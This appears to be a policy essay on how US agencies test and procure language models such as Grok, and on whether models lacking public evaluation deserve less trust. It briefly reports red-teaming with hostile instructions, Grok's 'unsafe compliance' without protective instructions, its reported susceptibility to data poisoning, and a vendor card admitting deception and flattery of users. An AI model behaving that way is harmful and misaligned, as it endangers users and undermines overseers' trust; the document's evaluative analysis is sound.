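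Results on political bias may be the least likely to carry over from the public version of a model to a government version, which may have quite different instructions and so could be more or less biased. Before Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, someone had apparently added an instruction to "not shy away" from certain claims.

The third kind of model runs on a classified network, which is cut off from the public internet. Reuters' *Exclusive-Grok falls flat in Washington, undercutting SpaceX's AI growth story* (2026) reported that xAI became one of seven companies to deploy on the Pentagon's classified networks in May. A public benchmark score is still a rough guide to what such a model can do, if outsiders know which version it is. But the model can't search the web, and it may have to summarise intelligence reports unlike anything in a public test. Anonymous members of the public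 can't reach it, but a foreign intelligence service may try to plant false information in the documents it reads.

| | Capability scores | Red-team findings on safeguards | Bias results |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public product, same version and settings** | Carry over | Carry over until the safeguards change | Carry over |
| **Government version** | Mostly carry over if the weights are the same | Carry over only if the safeguards are the same | Weak evidence if the instructions differ |
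| **Classified network** | A rough guide if the version is known | Little use | Little use |

Governments publish one kind of approval for these systems, but it concerns data security. When the Pentagon added Grok to GenAI.mil, it announced that the product had accreditation at Impact Level 5. Vincent explains that Impact Levels grade the cloud environments that hold the department's data, and that level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified information. A model could run in such an environment and still cite regulations that don't exist. FedRAMP, the security approval that civilian agencies use, has the same limit. In *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026), the head of an AI policy group notes that it would catch security weaknesses but would not help detect bias.

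### What American agencies must request from vendors

The White House Office of Management and Budget sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI. In December 2025 its director, Russell Vought, issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, to carry out President Trump's order against "woke AI". The memorandum applies, with some exceptions, to any language model an agency buys, and sets out two principles. A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be politically neutral, and its developer may not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

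Agencies must request at least four things from the vendor:

- an acceptable use policy, which lists permitted and forbidden uses
- a model card, system card or data card
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report answers that break the two principles, for which a general email inbox is enough.

Only the card is likely to contain test results, and the developer writes it. Vought observes that cards often include benchmark scores but does not require vendors to run any specific test, so even a careless developer could meet the minimum.

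An agency may request more information if its planned use seems to need it, and Vought suggests that this may be appropriate for models that interact with the public. The agency can ask for the vendor's own bias tests and the methods behind them, such as tests that use pairs of political prompts, the method Anthropic used to compare six models. It can also ask about the model's standing instructions, content filters, red-teaming and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations. All of this evidence comes from the vendor, and an agency could follow every requirement in the memo without seeing any results from an independent evaluator.

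The memo discourages agencies from demanding a model's weights. This probably does little to hinder bias testing, since the experiments by Goyal and colleagues suggest that a model's answers matter more than its internals. But an agency would need to collect those answers itself, and the memo includes no instruction to do so.

Under Vought's memo, agencies should make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But someone first has to find the violation. Hickok objects that complaints from users usually reach only the vendor, which has an interest in playing them down. The memo partly addresses this by requiring agencies to set up their own process for employees to report bad answers, but it does not require them to publish the reports.

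The exceptions cover some important models. National security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where practicable. The legal definition of such systems leaves out routine administration, so the rules may still apply to an unclassified assistant that fills in soldiers' travel forms. Agencies need to add the new terms to existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", or at the latest before they use an option to extend. Hickok calls this a massive loophole, because most leading developers already had contracts. xAI's 42-cent offer, for example, could run its whole 18 months without the new terms. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB renews it.

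Agencies often get a language model from a reseller or as part of a larger software product, which also weakens the rules. The reseller may know little about how the developer trained or tested the model, and Vought accepts that the information available will depend on the developer's willingness to help.

An earlier memorandum, M-25-22 of April 2025, covers AI purchases in general. According to Hickok, it requires independent evaluation, whereas M-26-04 does not mention such a requirement for language models. The newer memo supplements the older one without repealing it, so the requirement should still apply, but a purchasing officer who works only from the newer checklist could easily miss it. If the agency tests the model itself, the test is independent of the vendor, but it is second-party testing in the ISO sense, and the public may never see it.

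*The Trump Administration's Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026) adds that M-25-22 and a companion memo on the use of AI require testing before deployment and continuous monitoring for "high-impact" uses. An agency must stop any such use if it cannot sufficiently reduce the risks. These duties are more demanding than a request for the vendor's documents because they fall on the agency and apply to a particular use. For example, a model might be acceptable for drafting press releases but not for deciding who gets a disability payment.

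Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to bring their purchasing policies into line with M-26-04. The Energy Department set out its policy in *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026), an instruction to its purchasing staff dated 8 May. The letter covers the development and operation of AI systems as well as their purchase, which is the memo's main subject. Its published summary lists mandatory documentation standards, internal controls and contractual safeguards, but does not mention independent testing.

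The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the rest of the government, wrote its own AI clause. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to a draft in August 2026, according to Will's *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (2026). They disliked the neutrality terms and feared it might exclude open-source AI. GSA issued the clause about a month later. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that some of the earlier critics were relieved but still worried about how it would work in practice.

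### What the General Services Administration tests

GSA also tests models itself. Its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* describes an AI Safety Team made up of representatives from its main offices. Because GSA buys models and supplies them to other agencies, this is second-party testing.

Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, explained how the agency tests models in an interview for FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models, including Grok, output hate speech* in the summer of 2025. The team measures how well a model performs and withstands attacks, and whether it produces hate speech. The testers first run the model without standing instructions, then with ordinary ones, and finally with hostile ones meant to make it misbehave. A safety board considers the results. Whitman also wanted to find out whether models match what vendors tell agencies about them.

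Running a model in all three ways shows how much its good behaviour depends on its instructions. Suppose a model gives a hateful answer to 2 of 1,000 provocative requests with ordinary instructions and to 200 of 1,000 with none. An agency could use it fairly safely in a product that always includes the ordinary instructions, but letting every office write its own would carry a large risk that testing with ordinary instructions alone would not reveal.

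GSA approves whole "families" of models, which is a weakness of the method because related models can behave quite differently, as Grok 4.1 Fast and Grok 4.3 did in the test by Phan and colleagues. If an approval of Grok 4 extends to its successors, it may cover a model that the team never tested. Whitman did not explain how GSA decides when a new version needs a new evaluation.

The public can see some of the testing tools but very few of the results. A GSA employee has published code for red-teaming software called ViolentUTF, with a guide that mentions testing for toxicity and misinformation. FedScoop linked the code to the agency's evaluations, but GSA's spokespeople did not answer questions about which other tools the agency used or whether it tested for misinformation. GSA's verdict on Grok 4 became public because an unnamed official described it to a reporter, without giving scores,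 the number of tests or a margin of error.

Agencies can try out models themselves on USAi, a platform that GSA launched in 2025 as a free "evaluation suite". More than 25 agencies were using it by June 2026, and GSA planned to add 16 more by the end of the year (Bordoloi, *GSA Plans to Expand AI Evaluation Platform to 16 More Federal Agencies*, 2026). GSA began charging for it around the beginning of September (Will, *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*, 2026). In return for payment, GSA intends to handle purchasing and testing for the agencies that use it (FedScoop, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?*, 2026).

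Central testing makes sense for a small agency that could never afford to evaluate a frontier model. It also means that one team's mistake can affect dozens of agencies, each of which may assume that someone else has checked. According to a government statement that Hickok quotes, USAi has no guardrails "beyond those provided by our model providers", so it does little to limit the damage from such a mistake.

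CAISI agreed in March 2026 to help GSA develop better methods for evaluating models. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) says the two will work on evaluating models on the tasks officials do, and on tools for measuring performance after deployment. This could fill a large gap, since public benchmarks seldom resemble office work in a particular agency. The announcement promises guidelines for agencies but does not commit anyone to publishing results for particular models.

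### How Grok entered the federal government

More is known about the government's internal reviews of Grok than about its reviews of most other models, mainly because people who had seen them talked to reporters. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office declined to use Grok during the Biden administration. Its concerns included weak safeguards, training data that were hard to trace, and too little red-teaming by xAI. In November 2024 the NSA reviewed several language models and found security problems in Grok that others, including Claude, did not have. The classified review deterred some parts of the Pentagon from using Grok.

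Under President Trump, the same Pentagon office gave xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, with similar awards to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubted that anyone had tested the four companies' models properly first. In the institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, Khlaaf argued that military testing usually takes much longer than these contracts allowed. The Pentagon had also recently halved its operational testing office.

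Grok's antisemitic posts and the release of Grok 4 also came in July 2025. xAI published no system card with Grok 4, so buyers lacked even the developer's own account of its safety tests. In the card it published later, xAI acknowledged deception, flattery of users and political bias, but Hickok found no meaningful detail on what the company had done about them. The card for Grok 4.1 did not contain the word "bias". Either card might have satisfied the minimum in M-26-04, which came into force that December.

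GSA's safety team then examined Grok 3 and Grok 4. The testers tried to reproduce the antisemitic answers, looked for systematic bias and tried to find the cause. The agency's data office concluded from their results that officials could use Grok 4 within the team's guidelines, and GSA announced the 42-cent agreement on 25 September. The unnamed official added that GSA was still monitoring the model and running safety benchmarks.

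More than 30 advocacy groups had already asked OMB to keep Grok out of the government, arguing in a letter of 28 August that using it went against the administration's own policy on ideological bias. They wrote again in October and in February 2026. By the last letter, Public Citizen's *Third Follow-Up on Federal Procurement of Grok AI* (2026), they also objected to Grok's sexualised images. Grok had made an estimated three million of these in a few days around the new year, including tens of thousands that depicted children, according to research that Branch cites. Elon Musk announced in January that xAI would limit the image tools to paying customers.

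The images are some evidence of how carefully xAI tests its products before release, which matters a good deal to a buyer who has to rely on the vendor's own tests. They are only weak evidence of how well Grok summarises a supply contract, and a government version could leave out image generation altogether. Hickok and Branch both belong to organisations that campaigned against federal use of Grok, so their accounts probably stress its failures.

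The *Journal* published its story in late February 2026, days after news that the Pentagon had agreed to use Grok in classified systems. A GSA team had sent top officials a report that described "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance in unguarded configurations", meaning that Grok complied too readily with harmful requests when it ran without protective instructions or filters. People who had reviewed Grok in government said testing also showed it was unusually vulnerable to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model depends on. The published account does not explain how the testers measured this. Officials found Grok good at playing an enemy in war games, where a model that rarely refuses requests may be useful.

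The team led by Matthew Johnson, then the Pentagon's chief of responsible AI, sent memos up the chain of command about Grok's safety problems. He stepped down in February, partly over concerns that safety had become an afterthought, according to people familiar with the matter. Asked about this, he pointed to a public farewell post that praised the team.

GSA's approval of Grok 4 and its later warning could both be right, because a model can be acceptable with protective instructions and unsafe without them. GSA tests for that difference. The approval would then hold only where those protections are in place. Outsiders cannot check this explanation, because they know both findings only through the press. They do not know which protections GSA's guidelines require, or whether the warning concerned the same version.

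Josh Gruenbaum, who heads GSA's purchasing arm, replied that the agency rigorously evaluates frontier models, including xAI's, and had followed its established procedures. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department was excited to have xAI on board and looked forward to deploying Grok on GenAI.mil. Neither reply addressed the specific findings. Musk and xAI did not respond to the *Journal*.

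In a letter on 15 March, Warren (2026), a Democratic senator, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether the Pentagon had required xAI to fix the problems that the NSA and GSA had found, and whether it had put Grok through the normal testing for military purchases. She asked for unclassified answers by the end of the month. In July, Public Citizen filed a *Freedom of Information Act Request* (2026) for OMB's completed reviews of Grok. The group said that, to its knowledge, OMB had released none of them.

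The Pentagon had planned to put Grok on GenAI.mil in early 2026, according to the Department of War's *The War Department to Expand AI Arsenal on GenAI.mil With xAI*. It did so on 31 August, after Grok had already reached the classified networks. Hickok wrote in March that Grok was in wide use across the government, including on GenAI.mil, though it had not yet been added there. The August announcement, which calls the product Starshield AI's Grok for Government, does not explain the delay. The Pentagon may have needed the time for testing, security accreditation or something else.

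A model's presence on GenAI.mil is also a poor guide to how it did in tests. The Pentagon had planned to offer Claude there too, but left it out because of a dispute over its use. Anthropic insisted on contract terms barring mass surveillance of Americans and use in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, actions that a federal judge ruled illegal in August. xAI agreed to any lawful use, and its model Grok was included despite warnings from the government's own reviewers.

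By December 2026, Grok was available on the Pentagon's unclassified platform and through GSA's agreement, and xAI had a place on the classified networks. The 2024 NSA review, the Pentagon memos and the GSA reports had not led to a published evaluation that others could examine.

### What lists of AI uses reveal

Federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year, and these inventories are the main public record of which models civilian agencies use. In the 2025 inventories, Reuters found more than 400 entries that name a vendor. Of these, 234 involved technology based on OpenAI's models (including Microsoft Copilot), 33 involved Google's parent company, 26 involved Claude, and only three involved Grok or xAI.

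Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research, and the Election Assistance Commission were among those that reported using Grok, but both were running only limited trials. The commission told Reuters that it was still evaluating Grok. Reuters also describes staff at two other agencies using Grok for first drafts and social media posts, so the count of three probably misses some routine use.

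These figures cover little military use, because the inventory excludes the Pentagon and usually omits national security work. Many entries also leave the vendor's name blank, and agencies differ in what they count as a use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found AI use concentrated in a handful of large agencies, so a few agencies can have a large effect on the totals.

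Low use doesn't show that Grok tested badly, since staff may have preferred a product they already knew, or their agency may not have approved Grok. One Pentagon source told Reuters that many colleagues thought other models were better. There is stronger evidence of a failure at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where xAI lost a bid to build a product in April 2026. A person familiar with the matter said that Grok had not met the department's requirements. Other agencies can't learn much from this result without knowing whether those requirements concerned accuracy, security or something else. xAI did not answer Reuters' detailed questions about government use.

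Some inventory entries do mention testing. Branch found that the Energy Department listed both the pre-deployment testing and the impact assessment for Grok at Livermore as "in-progress" while staff were already using it to answer questions, summarise material and draft documents. Branch takes this as a sign that Grok was in use before its safety review was finished. That is a reasonable concern at a weapons laboratory, but a limited trial can also be part of the testing. The entry does not show which explanation is right, because it gives the status of the tests but not their content, and even a status of "completed" would not have shown whether Grok passed.

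The Department of Homeland Security's inventory has a similar gap. Hickok reports that its updated list, like the health department's, shows a significant increase in uses of language models. The list shows how these tools are spreading through the department, but readers need test results to judge whether they work. The list also can't show unofficial use. Reuters reported earlier that staff of Musk's Department of Government Efficiency told Homeland Security officials to use Grok, although the department had not approved it.

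Inventories can also change for reasons unrelated to testing. FedScoop reported that the Office of Personnel Management removed Claude from its inventory and added Grok and OpenAI's Codex after President Trump banned Anthropic's products across the government. Someone who compared only the two versions of the inventory might conclude that Claude had failed an evaluation.

The UK has a more detailed format, the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. Central government departments must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that deals directly with the public or significantly influences decisions about people. The record explains what the tool does, who is responsible for it, how people oversee its decisions, and what risks the department has identified. Departments can withhold information for reasons such as national security, so the records are unlikely to cover models on secret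 networks.

The template for British records has a field for the model's performance, and some departments give figures such as accuracy. Departments choose their own measures, however, and may describe their testing only in general terms. The standard does not require an outside evaluator to confirm the figures. If a department reports that its tool sorts 95% of letters correctly, a reader can ask how many letters the department checked and what happened to the other 5%. An American inventory entry that says only that testing is in progress contains no test result to examine.

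## Does a model without public evaluation deserve less trust?

A claimant who looks up a benefits agency's chatbot in a public inventory may find only the vendor's name and a note that testing is in progress, but still has to decide how far to rely on the chatbot's answers. "Trust" can mean the claimant's attitude towards the chatbot, the chatbot's trustworthiness, or a judgement that the available evidence supports relying on it. Missing test results directly affect that judgement, but only sometimes affect the claimant's attitude or the chatbot's trustworthiness.

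### Trust, trustworthiness and warranted trust

Trust is an attitude, while trustworthiness is a property of the thing trusted. Someone who trusts the chatbot to explain the benefit rules acts on its answers and accepts the risk that they are wrong. The chatbot is trustworthy in this respect if it does explain the rules correctly. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* makes this distinction for people, and adds that we usually trust someone to do a particular thing. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply the same idea to AI. They call the particular thing a contract and argue that any discussion of trust in a model should state it. A model may be trustworthy for translating letters but not for calculating payments.

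Trust is warranted, in the sense used here, when the evidence available to a person supports relying on the system. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this justified trust, and calls trust well-grounded when its object really is trustworthy. If a claimant trusts a chatbot because of a rigorous test report that missed a serious flaw, their trust is justified but not well-grounded. A claimant who relies on an excellent chatbot only because its website looks professional has well-grounded trust that isn't justified.

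Jacovi and Miller use a slightly different definition, in which trust is warranted only if the model's trustworthiness causes it, so that making the model worse would reduce the trust. Trust based on a strict test meets this condition because a worse model would probably have failed, but trust based on a polished interface does not, since the interface would look the same if the answers got worse.

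When an agency withholds a model's test results, people have less reason to trust the model, but the lack of published results doesn't show whether the model is trustworthy. An official who has read the results may have good grounds for relying on the model, while a claimant who hasn't seen them has almost none.

### The argument

The case for trusting government models less when they have no public evaluation rests on four premises:

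1. People need evidence that a system is fit for its task before they rely on it for something important.
2. A seller's own evidence counts for less than an independent evaluator's.
3. Test results for the public version of a model may not hold for the government version.
4. Citizens cannot check tests that a government keeps secret.

If these are all true, citizens lack good evidence about such a model, and their trust in it is not warranted.

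### Relying on things without a test report

People who cross bridges and take medicines without reading a safety report still have indirect evidence that they are safe. Bridges, for example, rarely fall, engineers inspect them, and the news reports a collapse. A newly installed language model has no such record, which is a reason to ask for a safety report on it.

A record of use can eventually replace a formal test. Jacovi and Miller regard cases from deployment as the most representative evidence of how a model behaves, although the mix of cases may change over time. If an agency published how often appeal panels overturned decisions made with a model's help, citizens could learn a lot without seeing a benchmark score. But people may be harmed while the record builds up. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) describes a Dutch scandal in which a government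 algorithm led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families and disproportionately targeted people with dual nationality or a migrant background.

A more philosophical objection is that trust always goes beyond the evidence, so someone who checks everything isn't trusting at all. This is plausible for friendships. But most philosophers distinguish trust from reliance, because a broken alarm clock can disappoint us but not betray us as a person can. On that view, citizens rely on the model and trust the officials who chose it. Asking for evidence about the model doesn't insult it, and officials who spend public money can expect to have to justify their choices.

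How much evidence people need depends on the stakes. Suppose that relying on a fit model brings a gain G, relying on an unfit one brings a loss L, and p is the chance that the model is fit. Relying on it pays on average if

p > L / (G + L).

If the loss is four times the gain, as it might be for someone who could miss an appeal deadline, the chance needs to be above 80%. A 20% chance is enough if the loss is a quarter of the gain, as with a draft that a colleague will check.

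Claimants often can't choose another benefits office, but they still need evidence to decide whether to check an answer with a member of staff, appeal against a decision or complain to a legislator.

### A vendor's test and an independent test

Suppose that a citizen thinks there is a 70% chance that a model is fit for its task. The vendor then announces that the model has passed its test, which 95% of fit models and 70% of unfit ones would pass. By Bayes's rule, the chance that the model is fit becomes

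(0.70 × 0.95) / (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.70) = 0.665/0.875 = 0.76,

or 76%. If the model instead passes an independent test that 90% of fit models and only 20% of unfit ones would pass, the chance becomes

(0.70 × 0.90) / (0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.63/0.69 ≈ 0.91,

or about 91%. A claimant who needs 80% could rely on the model after the independent pass but not after the vendor's. If nobody reports a test, the chance may simply stay at 70%.

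These pass rates are invented, but they show why a pass is informative only if unfit models would usually fail. The effect of a pass also depends on what people believed beforehand:

| Chance before the test | After the vendor's pass | After the independent pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 37% | 66% |
| 70% | 76% | 91% |
| 95% | 96% | 99% |

Neither test adds much to excellent evidence from years of use. The independent one helps a good deal when someone has serious doubts, though perhaps not enough for them to rely on the model for anything important.

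Vendors can fairly object that they know their models best, have complete access to them, and could lose customers if they mislead anyone. A vendor that sells to the US government may also fear punishment. Hickok quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, telling senators that the repercussions for selling the government an inaccurate model are "pretty harsh". But Hickok says the administration had not imposed any.

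The calculation doesn't depend on who runs the test. A vendor's test that failed 80% of unfit models would be as informative as an independent test that did the same. But outsiders rarely know how many unfit models a vendor's test would pass, or whether the vendor ran other tests and left out the bad results. Brundage and colleagues add that letting companies check their own work has a poor record in other industries. If vendor tests had unrelated weaknesses, a model would have to pass about five of them to match one pass on the independent test. Tests from the same company probably share some weaknesses, so it would take more than five.

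A vendor's unfavorable results deserve more weight than its favorable ones. If the model failed the vendor's lenient test, the chance that it is fit would fall from 70% to 28%, because fit models hardly ever fail that test. When a developer admits in a system card that its model deceives users, readers have little reason to think the developer is exaggerating.

### When the government uses a different version

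Public results for general ability often apply to a government version too, but results for safeguards and political bias are less likely to. This matters because, as Jacovi and Miller explain, a test supports trust only if its cases resemble those the system will meet in use and it measures what the system is being trusted to do.

Even a strong test result is weaker evidence about the government version when people don't know how that version differs from the one tested. Suppose the public version passes the independent test, and a citizen thinks the result is equally likely to apply fully to the government version or not at all. The chance that the government version is fit is 91% in the first case and 70% in the second, so the citizen's estimate is the average, about 81%. An agency could remove much of this doubt by publishing the version number and a short list of the changes, without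 releasing any test results.

### Tests that citizens cannot check

Few citizens would read a 21-page evaluation if a government published it, but they would still benefit because other people could read it for them. Jacovi and Miller call this gaining trust by proxy, through the opinion of an expert. A citizen can benefit from FutureHouse's check of Humanity's Last Exam without repeating it, but still has to decide which experts to believe.

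A secret test can still give citizens some evidence if the government announces the result. Suppose they hear that a model passed but don't know whether the test was as lenient as the vendor's or as strict as the independent one. If they thought both equally likely before hearing the result, their confidence that the model is fit should rise from 70% to about 83%. An official who differs from them only in knowing that the test was strict can be 91% confident.

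If the government announces nothing, citizens know only that an agency is using the model. They can't assume that the model passed its tests, because staff at an American nuclear weapons laboratory were already using Grok while it was still being tested. An agency's use of a model would be good evidence that it deserves trust if agencies always tested strictly and never used a model that failed.

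The argument therefore holds for important uses, where 70% or even 83% may be too low, but not for trivial ones. It also supports withholding trust, which is different from distrust. According to Jacovi and Miller, a person distrusts a model only if they believe it may act against their interests. A missing report is usually no evidence of that. A claimant who knows nothing about a chatbot's accuracy should check its answer before acting on it, rather than assume it is wrong and possibly miss a payment.

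### When silence is bad news

Sometimes a missing result should lower people's opinion of a model. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued that if sellers can cheaply prove the quality of their goods, buyers should assume the worst of any seller who does not do so.

Suppose five models would score 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 on a strict test. Their makers know the scores and can prove them for free, and buyers pay according to the score they expect. If every maker is silent, buyers expect the average, 50, so the makers of the two best models gain by publishing. The three remaining models have an average of 30, so the maker of the model that scores 50 publishes too. The last two have an average of 20, so the maker of the model that scores 30 also publishes. Only the model that scores 10 is left, so buyers are right to assume that a model without a published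 score has the lowest one.

The conclusion changes if publishing is expensive. Suppose it costs a maker as much as 25 points are worth. The makers of the models that score 90 and 70 still publish. The maker of the model that scores 50 does not, because publishing would leave it with 25 points' worth after the cost, and buyers will pay for 30, the average of the three models without published scores. A buyer who assumed the worst about a model without a published score would therefore think this middling model was terrible.

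Publishing test results can harm AI developers even when the testing is cheap. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, point out that a company that documents its system's limitations shows regulators, competitors and people who want to sue it where the system is weak. Disclosing a risk without fixing it may hurt the company more than never mentioning it. A rival that publishes almost nothing avoids these problems.

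A missing evaluation also does not imply a poor model when demand for evaluations is weak, because a seller gains nothing from proving quality to buyers who ignore the proof or cannot assess it. In a 2026 survey of 56 venture capital investors that Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite, 73% agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially, but only 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Federal purchasing rules do not require any particular test, so a vendor can make a sale without publishing a good result. Buyers who cannot distinguish good products from bad ones may discount every seller's claims equally, a situation the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons.

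If a secrecy rule applies to good and bad results alike, the lack of published results is no evidence about whether a model is fit. In the earlier example, suppose that developers would publish test results for 80% of fit models and 40% of unfit ones. Silence then lowers the chance that a model is fit from 70% to 44%. If a rule forbids all developers to publish, the chance stays at 70%. Since officials reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports, the absence of a report on an American model is very weak evidence about that model.

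A developer's failure to publish evaluation results is a bad sign when testing is affordable, nothing forbids publication, competitors publish, and buyers pay attention. At least some of these conditions held when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, although the reason could have been haste rather than bad results. An agency also deserves some suspicion if it could easily publish a bias test of a public chatbot and refuses. But an agency has less reason than a company to publish even good results, because they win it few votes or customers, while poor results risk bad headlines.

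### The case for secrecy

Published results can help attackers. A report on how to get past a model's filters gives them a method they would otherwise have to find themselves, and a table of scores could show a foreign intelligence service which of an army's models is easiest to mislead. Publishing the questions can ruin a test, because models may then be trained on them. A detailed report may also reveal how a company builds its models. Brundage and colleagues want much more outside scrutiny, but they accept that many of these details are legitimately confidential and that the public would need experts to interpret them.

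Secrecy may also allow more testing. Government testing is voluntary, so a developer that fears an embarrassing public report can refuse. It may still agree to a confidential test, which may protect people if it leads the developer to fix a flaw.

Officials with security clearance can also check things that citizens cannot. When a model helps an officer plan supplies on a classified network, the officer's trust matters more than the public's, and a secret report can fully justify that trust. But the officials who read the report may belong to the organisation that chose the model, and may find it easier to ignore a warning that nobody else can see. The public learned of internal warnings about Grok only because people leaked them.

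These reasons are much stronger for some kinds of information than for others:

| Information | Case for withholding it |
|---|---|
| A working attack | Strong until the developer fixes the weakness |
| Test questions | Strong while the test is in use |
| Detailed scores for hacking or weapons knowledge | Moderate, because they can help both attackers and defenders |
| A benefits chatbot's error rates for different groups | Weak |
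| The version, the date of the test and the tester's name | Weak, unless the model's use is secret |

A government that withholds everything because some of it is dangerous gives up warranted trust that it could have had at almost no risk.

### Partial disclosure

An agency could publish its test method and pass mark but withhold the scores. Outsiders could then judge how strict the test was but not whether the model had passed, so the agency would also have to promise to use only models that pass. If citizens had good reason to believe that promise, they could infer that any model in use had passed, and in the running example their confidence would rise to the official's 91%. This approach would suit hacking tests, where the exact scores are more sensitive than the method.

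Another possibility is to let outside assessors see the evidence and publish their conclusions. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) presents audits as a way to get scrutiny without exposing a company's technology. It also cites a list of 43 questionable research practices that misrepresent what AI systems can do but fall short of misconduct. Assessors who see only a final score would miss many of these practices, which is a reason to show them the underlying records. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing a summary or redacted version of the report and giving the full report to company boards, executives and sometimes regulators.

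Independent assessors of classified systems would need security clearance, and the government would have some power over them because it could withdraw that clearance. The public also has to trust the assessors, and critics consider some of the existing ones too close to the AI companies. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that some people with ties to Washington are thinking of founding new evaluators. These evaluators would have fewer ties to the AI companies but perhaps more to the officials whose purchases they would assess.

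Inspectors and legislators can use legal powers that an invited assessor lacks. The New York State comptroller's review of hiring-tool audits is one example. An inspector could read a secret evaluation of a model and report whether the test covered the version in use, whether the model passed, and whether the agency fixed the faults. Legislators could do something similar through committees that handle classified material, but few legislators are experts on AI, and their conclusions may follow party lines. A joint statement by members of opposing parties would be more convincing than one from either side.

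Publishing the results is better than any of these arrangements for a chatbot that answers the public, and there is seldom a strong reason not to. For a classified system, a published method and an inspector's report could give citizens reasonable evidence without helping an attacker much.

### What people say they want

In polls, large majorities of Americans support independent testing of AI systems. In a 2025 Gallup survey of American adults, reported in Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, compared with 48% who thought the government should and 37% who thought each company should. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a June survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported making companies publish safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and 89% supported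 independent review before deployment.

British opinion is similar. According to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*, 89% of people in a poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, supported independent oversight of AI. The institute's earlier survey, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), found that laws and regulations would make 72% of people more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023.

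It's easy to support a safeguard in a survey, and respondents may not have thought much about who should provide it. Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a model. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they didn't know enough to have an opinion. The ranking was different when the advocacy group Fathom (2025) asked whom Americans trust to govern AI, with 56% trusting independent experts, 50% technology companies, and 35% the federal government. The questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but independent experts do well in both the Gallup and the Fathom surveys.

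People are more doubtful about governments' own use of AI. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, asked people in its member countries about six possible benefits of this use, and 35% were not confident that any of them would happen. About 43% expected services better suited to their needs, but 35% expected fair treatment and 34% expected openness about how governments use AI. The strongest predictor of optimism was a belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This fits the idea that outside checks increase trust, but it is only a correlation, and people who like new technology may answer both questions favourably.

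Trust in AI also only partly predicts how much people use it. *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025), which covers 47 countries, found that 58% of people see AI systems as trustworthy but only 46% are willing to trust them, while 72% accept their use at least moderately. The correlation between trust and use was 0.48, so differences in trust account for only about 23% of the variation in use.

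### What changes trust in experiments

Experiments that test whether a certificate changes people's minds have had much less encouraging results than the surveys. In *Formal verification for robo-advisors*, Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues (2025) asked 520 people in Germany to imagine that they had inherited €100,000 and could let an adviser invest some of it. One group got an AI adviser with no information about its quality. A second got an AI adviser with a certificate from TÜV, a well-known German testing organisation, and a third got one with a mathematical proof that it worked correctly. The fourth group got a human adviser.

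| AI adviser | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average investment | Median investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quality information | 3.16 | €51,673 | €50,000 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | €50,000 |
| Mathematically proven | 3.04 | €56,020 | €65,000 |

None of the differences in trust or investment was statistically significant. If anything, people invested slightly more with the advisers they said they trusted slightly less. The proof made them feel they understood the adviser better, even though the description didn't explain how the adviser chose investments.

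The experiment's limitations may have hidden an effect. Nobody risked real money, and the sample was too small to detect slight differences reliably. People who saw the certificate also read that it did not ensure that the adviser worked correctly. That is true of many certificates, but reading it could easily have cancelled out any reassurance the certificate gave.

Earlier results are mixed. Tausch and colleagues cite two studies in which labels did not affect trust and one in which seals on shopping websites increased it. They also cite a survey where about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. So people can say that certification matters to them and then behave much the same without it. Some also read too much into a seal. Shoppers in one older study took a seal for sound business and security practices as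 a sign that the products were good.

People may also prefer outside certifiers without being influenced by their certificates. In the small interview study *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), labels from an unbiased third party were the most popular option, and opinions on self-certification were mixed. The study recorded opinions, so it can't show whether anyone would use a labelled system differently.

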